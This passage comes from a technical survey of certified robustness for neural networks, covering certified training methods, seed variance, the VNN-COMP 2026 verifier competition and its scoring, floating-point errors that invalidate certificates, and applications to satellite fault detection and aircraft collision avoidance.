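Adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives an upper limit on the robust share. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this share is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The ranges overlap, so the wider network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust.

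Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, which also have seven layers, show roughly how much performance is lost by making a network certifiable. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 88.67%, about 5 points higher than the narrower competition network. At 8/255, it had 73.55%, which was 16 points higher. The certifiable competition network also lost some robustness at 8/255, where its robust share is at most 36.8%, compared with the adversarially trained network's 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack.

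### Distillation and the current best results

Melis and colleagues tried to retain more of the adversarially trained network's accuracy through distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Their method, AD-CERT, uses an adversarially trained teacher and trains the student to give an adversarial image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The student's interval loss is the second term in the training loss, as in MTL-IBP.

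The teacher's probabilities also give the student a finite target margin. If the teacher assigns 0.9 to one class and 0.05 to another, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the objective smoother.

Distillation must include adversarial images for the student to retain the teacher's robustness. A CIFAR-10 student trained to match its teacher only on unaltered images, with no interval loss, had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. With adversarial images, the student's accuracy was 41.64%.

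The next table gives each method's standard accuracy, then its certified accuracy. Most figures for earlier methods come from CTBench, a benchmark that retuned those methods in a common framework. CC-DIST is another distillation method, which matches internal features instead of output probabilities. The competition row uses the network with the higher certified accuracy in each setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
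|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.89 / 28.35 |
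| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks that Melis and colleagues compared. The competition networks have higher standard and certified accuracy than AD-CERT at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, although they use the older MTL-IBP loss. Their TinyImageNet network is wider, which somewhat favours them in that comparison. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.35 points higher than theirs, but its standard accuracy is 3.5 points lower. SortNet has by far the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, but it is not a ReLU network, and its architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1.

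Tuning explains part of this pattern. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object that researchers usually report one configuration per method, although each method can trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy to varying degrees. They tuned all the important hyperparameters jointly and kept the configurations that no other configuration beat on both measures. Most methods outperformed their published results. SABR tended to lead at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. Recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii.

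The table above shows this for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, certified accuracy was only 0.56 points higher with AD-CERT than with plain interval training, though standard accuracy was 5.2 points higher. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 9.1 points higher.

Tuning also affects comparisons between the distillation methods. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, it certified 59.80% at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT. It had reached 64.60% with its own published settings.

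### How regions move during training

All these methods move region boundaries on purpose, but the boundaries may also move without any special penalty. Humayun and colleagues (2024) measured this with local complexity, which counts the neuron boundaries near an input x. They passed the points x + ru and x − ru through the network for several orthogonal directions u, and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others. The count is approximate in deeper layers, because a neuron may switch on or off between the points but have the same state at all of them.

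Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity around the data first fell during training, then rose and fell again. During the second fall, which came long after test accuracy had levelled off, accuracy under attack rose. They use the term "region migration" for this late movement of boundaries away from the data. They measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that can fail when gradients vanish, as Burfitt and colleagues found in networks trained for a long time. Part of the apparent gain in robustness could therefore be due to gradient masking.

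In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and again found that robustness rose as local complexity fell. They propose that massive activations, a few hidden values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, cause the boundaries to move away from the data. By the linear distance formula, a very large coordinate in a layer's input vector increases that vector's distance to the hyperplane of every neuron that gives the coordinate enough weight.

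However, this distance is in the hidden space, not the input space. Multiplying one layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the hidden distances ten times as large without changing the network's function or its regions in the input space. Fahradyan and colleagues also prove a version for balls around the input, but it assumes that one coordinate already dominates the vector entering the first layer, which is not true of an ordinary image.

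They also set the largest activations in trained networks to zero. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero. Consistency is the share of predictions that an attack fails to change, whether or not those predictions are correct.

| Model | Activations removed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
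| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |

The experiment is good evidence that massive activations keep local complexity low in these networks, but weaker evidence that low local complexity causes robustness. Removing the largest activations also damaged the networks in other ways, as the fall in accuracy shows, and the random control changed the hidden vector much less. The link during training is a correlation, since the margins and weight sizes may change at the same time.

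### Differences between random seeds

Networks with the same architecture, data and training method still differ if they start from different random seeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to classify images of the Martian surface as showing frost or not. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached a fixed threshold, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image.

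The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified at an l_infinity radius of 0.007 varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

| Dataset | l_infinity radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
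| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The small number of images can't explain the MNIST result. Drawing 100 images at random would give a standard deviation of about 5 points at an average of 54%, and all ten networks were tested on the same images. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. For Mars frost the correlation fell as low as 0.311, though some of that inconsistency is probably chance because each half had only 50 images.

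The experiment doesn't show how much the robustness radius varied. A query that ran out of time counted as a failure, so some networks may have been harder to verify without being less robust. The share certified also falls steeply between radii 0.006 and 0.008, so a modest difference in the typical certified radius produces a large difference in the share certified at 0.007.

Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the largest gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. Those gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. But Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the 11 papers studied methods intended to improve certified robustness. Results from such methods may vary much less between seeds, so the 28.9-point figure can't serve as an error bar for the gains in those papers.

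The MNIST experiment shows that similar standard accuracy is no evidence of similar certified accuracy, and that researchers need to measure the variation between seeds for each method. If that variation were as large as in the MNIST experiment, even an average over ten runs would have a standard error of 9 points. The rise from 0.0% to 96.4% certified accuracy on MNIST with MMR and adversarial training is too large to be plausibly explained by seeds. The 0.13-point difference between interval training and MTL-IBP in CTBench, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, could easily come from seeds.

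## Verification tools in use: competitions, rounding errors and real applications

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a faster tool proves more images robust in the same time. The main public comparison of verifiers is a competition held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives the results from July 2026, when 11 teams entered 13 tools.

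### Rules and scores

Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The limit was 20 seconds for some queries and averaged 20 minutes for the largest network. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with a graphics processor or one with more CPUs.

A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. An incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One error cancels 15 correct answers, and guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The regular track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

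| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Queries solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

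The first four rows show the top four tools. According to Le and Cao, alpha-beta-CROWN had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, which came ninth, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting.

Eight tools gave a total of 1,135 incorrect results, including missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

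### Answers that nobody can check

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a query. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a claim that the property holds counts as correct, whether or not the tool has proved it.

SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and can report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but 204 of them earned points.

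A benchmark of vision transformers shows how much this can affect the scores. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 queries were robust, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and found no counterexamples. Because ACT received full marks, alpha-beta-CROWN lost 38.5 points, out of the 56 by which it fell short of the maximum. ACT may be right, but a program that always answered "robust" would have scored the same. The designers had removed images with known adversarial examples from the benchmark, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

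Two other benchmarks test for errors directly. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, much as the hardness proof described earlier does. Four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect results. The other contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks have difficulty finding. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave its only incorrect result on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave its other eight there.

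### Why the solved shares are not success rates

The next table gives the share of queries solved on five image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Queries | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 68.0% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Certified-training networks | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
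| Vision transformers | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 31.5% | 35.0% |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, far more than exact region search can handle. But its queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and a small enough change leaves most neurons stable. The result shows that verifiers can run on a network this large, but not that the network is robust at the radii common in attack experiments.

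For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100 and 35 on TinyImageNet but proved no image robust, because the filter had removed the easy proofs.

The certified-training benchmark can be compared directly with the unfiltered queries it was drawn from. In the run on the full test sets described earlier, alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 5% of all images, or about 8% of those that the networks classify correctly (for the others there is nothing to prove). The designers then sampled by difficulty, so that queries that had timed out made up 30% of the benchmark. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN left 37% of the benchmark unsolved.

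Filtering therefore makes verifiers look worse on these networks than they are. The choice of networks favours verifiers, because many of the networks are small or trained to be easy to verify. The solved share for an ordinary network at the same radius could be close to zero. The size of both biases is unknown for networks in general, so no figure in the table estimates how often a verifier would settle an arbitrary query.

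### A comparison on 79 networks

Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) instead compared complete verifiers without tuning them, as a user might run them. They checked local robustness in the l_infinity norm on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

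No verifier was best on every query, and the leading tools often solved different queries. König and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where two verifiers for fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN, each solved many queries that the other did not. They also found that most tools handled only ReLU networks.

A ranking by total queries solved doesn't show this. Suppose tool A solves 80 of 100 queries and tool B solves 60, including 15 that A cannot. Together they solve 95. To divide the credit, König and colleagues use the Shapley value, which averages what each tool adds over every order in which the tools could be combined. B adds 60 queries if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 37.5. A's is 57.5, and the two values add up to 95.

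The study predates the current tools. In 2026 the top two tools solved nearly the same number of queries on most benchmarks. This leaves less room for combining them to help, though the totals don't show whether both solved the same queries.

### True on paper, false in the program

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. A standard 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits, so storing a value near 10 can introduce an error of up to half a millionth, and a network performs thousands or millions of operations. Suppose a verifier proves that the smallest margin in a ball is 0.0000001. If rounding errors add up to 0.000001 when the network runs, the computed margin can be negative, and the network then gives a different label inside the certified ball.

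The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Processors and software libraries use different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different functions.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can invalidate robustness certificates. They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the complete verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust, and darkened each one until it could only just be certified. They then ran five implementations of each network and searched the certified ball for an image that the implementation would label differently. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10.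 The implementation with the largest rounding errors, which used a fast convolution method called Winograd, failed in half of its 64 cases.

These images were worst cases by design, so the 26% success rate does not measure how often ordinary certificates fail. For an image whose smallest margin is 0.1, rounding errors of a millionth make no difference.

An incomplete verifier is harder to exploit this way, because its loose bounds leave some margin for error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false in all five implementations.

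Malicious weights are a realistic concern if someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) constructed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Flawless arithmetic in the verifier doesn't remove the problem. A supplier could change the labels using a neuron that is based on a sum like the one above and is on in one deployment and off in another. A verifier that analyses only the ideal network cannot detect the difference, because the sum there is always 1.

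### Accounting for rounding

Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness at radius 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999 does not reliably account for rounding errors, because nothing guarantees that the errors stay within that margin, and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge them.

A sound alternative adds a bound on the rounding error to every operation, but the bounds accumulate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tested GPUPoly, a verifier of this kind, on five networks. For 32-bit execution, GPUPoly's single-precision analysis proved almost nothing on four of them. When GPUPoly calculated in double precision but still allowed for the network's rounding, it lost most of its exact-arithmetic certificates on three networks. The paper's method runs the network at higher precision to measure the rounding error before deployment, then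 uses a bound to extend the result over the ball. It assumes standard floating-point behaviour, which some hardware and software settings don't follow.

Developers can also restrict the network to a coarse grid of numbers. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. The program and the verifier then compute the same function. But this requires training a different kind of network, for which robust training is less well studied.

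Le and Cao cite a floating-point error benchmark by Manino and colleagues on which 3% of verifiers' answers were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 competition the same query could get different answers on different hardware.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance. Under this rule, one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct, because a network can be robust on a ball of radius 0.1 and have an adversarial example at distance 0.10001.

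Under the VNN-COMP 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime as the reference program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool.

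The reference program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid there and invalid on other hardware. The rules make the decision reproducible, but it still depends on the implementation. They also leave proofs unchecked, though the organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Faults in satellite reaction wheels

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) checks a system that detects early signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheel, a motor-driven disc that turns the satellite and can't be repaired in orbit. The system uses measurements of the wheel's speed and friction. An ordinary program first turns each time series into two histograms of changes in friction. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs, then decide whether a certain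 type of fault is present and how urgent it is.

The perturbations represent sensor noise, sensor drift, a change in the signal's scale and lost data. They apply to the time series, but the verifier, Marabou, can only analyse the networks. The researchers therefore perturbed each series ten times, computed the histograms and found the smallest box that contained them. Marabou then checked whether the network gave every histogram in the box the same label, and the networks had so few neurons that it could always decide.

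The box only approximates the effect of the perturbation. An eleventh perturbed series might fall outside it, and the box also contains histograms that no series would produce. Using 100 perturbed copies instead of ten widened it by only about 2%, so ten were a reasonable sample. However, the proof covers only the network on the box, not the whole system under the original noise.

For most classes, removing up to half of the data points did not greatly reduce the share of series proven robust, but changing the signal's scale by more than 2% did. In one case, noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude gave a box in which Marabou found a histogram that the network assigned the wrong urgency level. The networks were more robust when Longuet and colleagues counted only whether a fault was detected, not its urgency.

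They also looked for larger regions with a guaranteed label. For one fault type, they proved that every histogram within certain limits on its shape and weighted sum gets the lowest urgency level. The limits excluded 11% of the known examples at that level. They found similar regions for the highest level and for the absence of the fault, but none for the middle level or for the other fault type.

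### Collision avoidance and component life

For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the competition's input set is a box of flight situations rather than a ball around one measured input. For instance, a box may contain situations where the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The property to be verified is a requirement on what the turning advice must or must not be throughout the box.

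Three tools settled each of the 186 queries on 45 networks within 116 seconds, although some had taken days or remained unfinished in the original work. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Each failure comes with a specific flight situation in which the network breaks the rule, and developers can examine that situation in a simulator. A proof covers every situation in the box, but it applies only to the network itself.

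The aerospace company Collins supplied three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. Because the output is a number rather than a label, robustness means that the estimate stays within a given range. The robustness queries let between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%, which can represent errors in a few readings. Other queries check that the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings shift, or that it lies in the expected range under given conditions.

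Seven tools solved all 62 queries, proving 45 properties and finding violations of 17. The published totals combine the three types of query, so they don't show how many of the 45 proofs concern robustness.

### The case against norm balls

For the component-life networks, a limit on each reading has a physical meaning. For images, critics object that a norm ball models harmless change poorly because it leaves out changes that matter and includes some that are not harmless.

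Moving a handwritten digit one pixel sideways doesn't change which digit it is, but it can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white. The l_infinity distance is then close to 1, far outside the usual ball of radius 0.1. Rotations have the same effect. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a small area by a large amount, so it also falls outside the ball. A certificate for the ball gives no guarantee against any of these changes.

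The opposite error is to choose a radius so large that the ball contains images of another class. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured imply that the l_infinity balls around some MNIST training images with different labels already overlap at radius 0.4.

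Defenders reply that robustness on a small ball is a necessary test. If every change in the ball is harmless, any reasonable set of harmless changes contains the ball, so a classifier that fails on the ball also fails on the larger set. A proof on the ball does not cover the larger set, so the test can rule a network out but can't establish that it is safe. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that the premise that every change in the ball is harmless is false at some radii researchers have used.

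König and colleagues add that small pixel changes represent realistic sensor errors, and that most verification problems can be rewritten as local robustness queries.

### Other sets of changes

Such a rewriting is exact when the change is linear in a few parameters. Let z be a short list of parameters, and let the changed image be x' = x + Pz for some matrix P. The first layer, with weights W and biases b, then computes

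Wx' + b = (WP)z + (Wx + b),

which is an ordinary first layer with z as its input. For a change of contrast c and brightness d, the columns of P are the image itself and a list of ones, so a network with 784 inputs becomes one with two. As long as no pixel leaves the valid range, the robustness radius in terms of c and d follows from the same theory of linear regions.

A rotation isn't linear in its angle, so verifiers usually enclose the rotated images in a larger set. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for camera movement by computing the range of each pixel as the camera moves or turns slightly. The verifier then checks all images within those ranges, including some that no camera position would produce, which makes proofs harder. The best tools proved 93 of 100 queries and found counterexamples for 6, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

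A second approach puts a generative network in front of the classifier. The generator turns an MNIST image and a few parameters into a sheared version of the digit, and the verifier checks a ball of parameters instead of a ball of pixels. Six tools solved all 72 queries in this benchmark, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8. The guarantee covers only the distortions that the generator can produce.

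Text has no obvious ball around an input. The safeNLP benchmark starts with a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine, and generates variants that keep its meaning. A language model converts each variant into 30 numbers, and the smallest box around these points becomes the input set for a small classifier. The top two tools proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.
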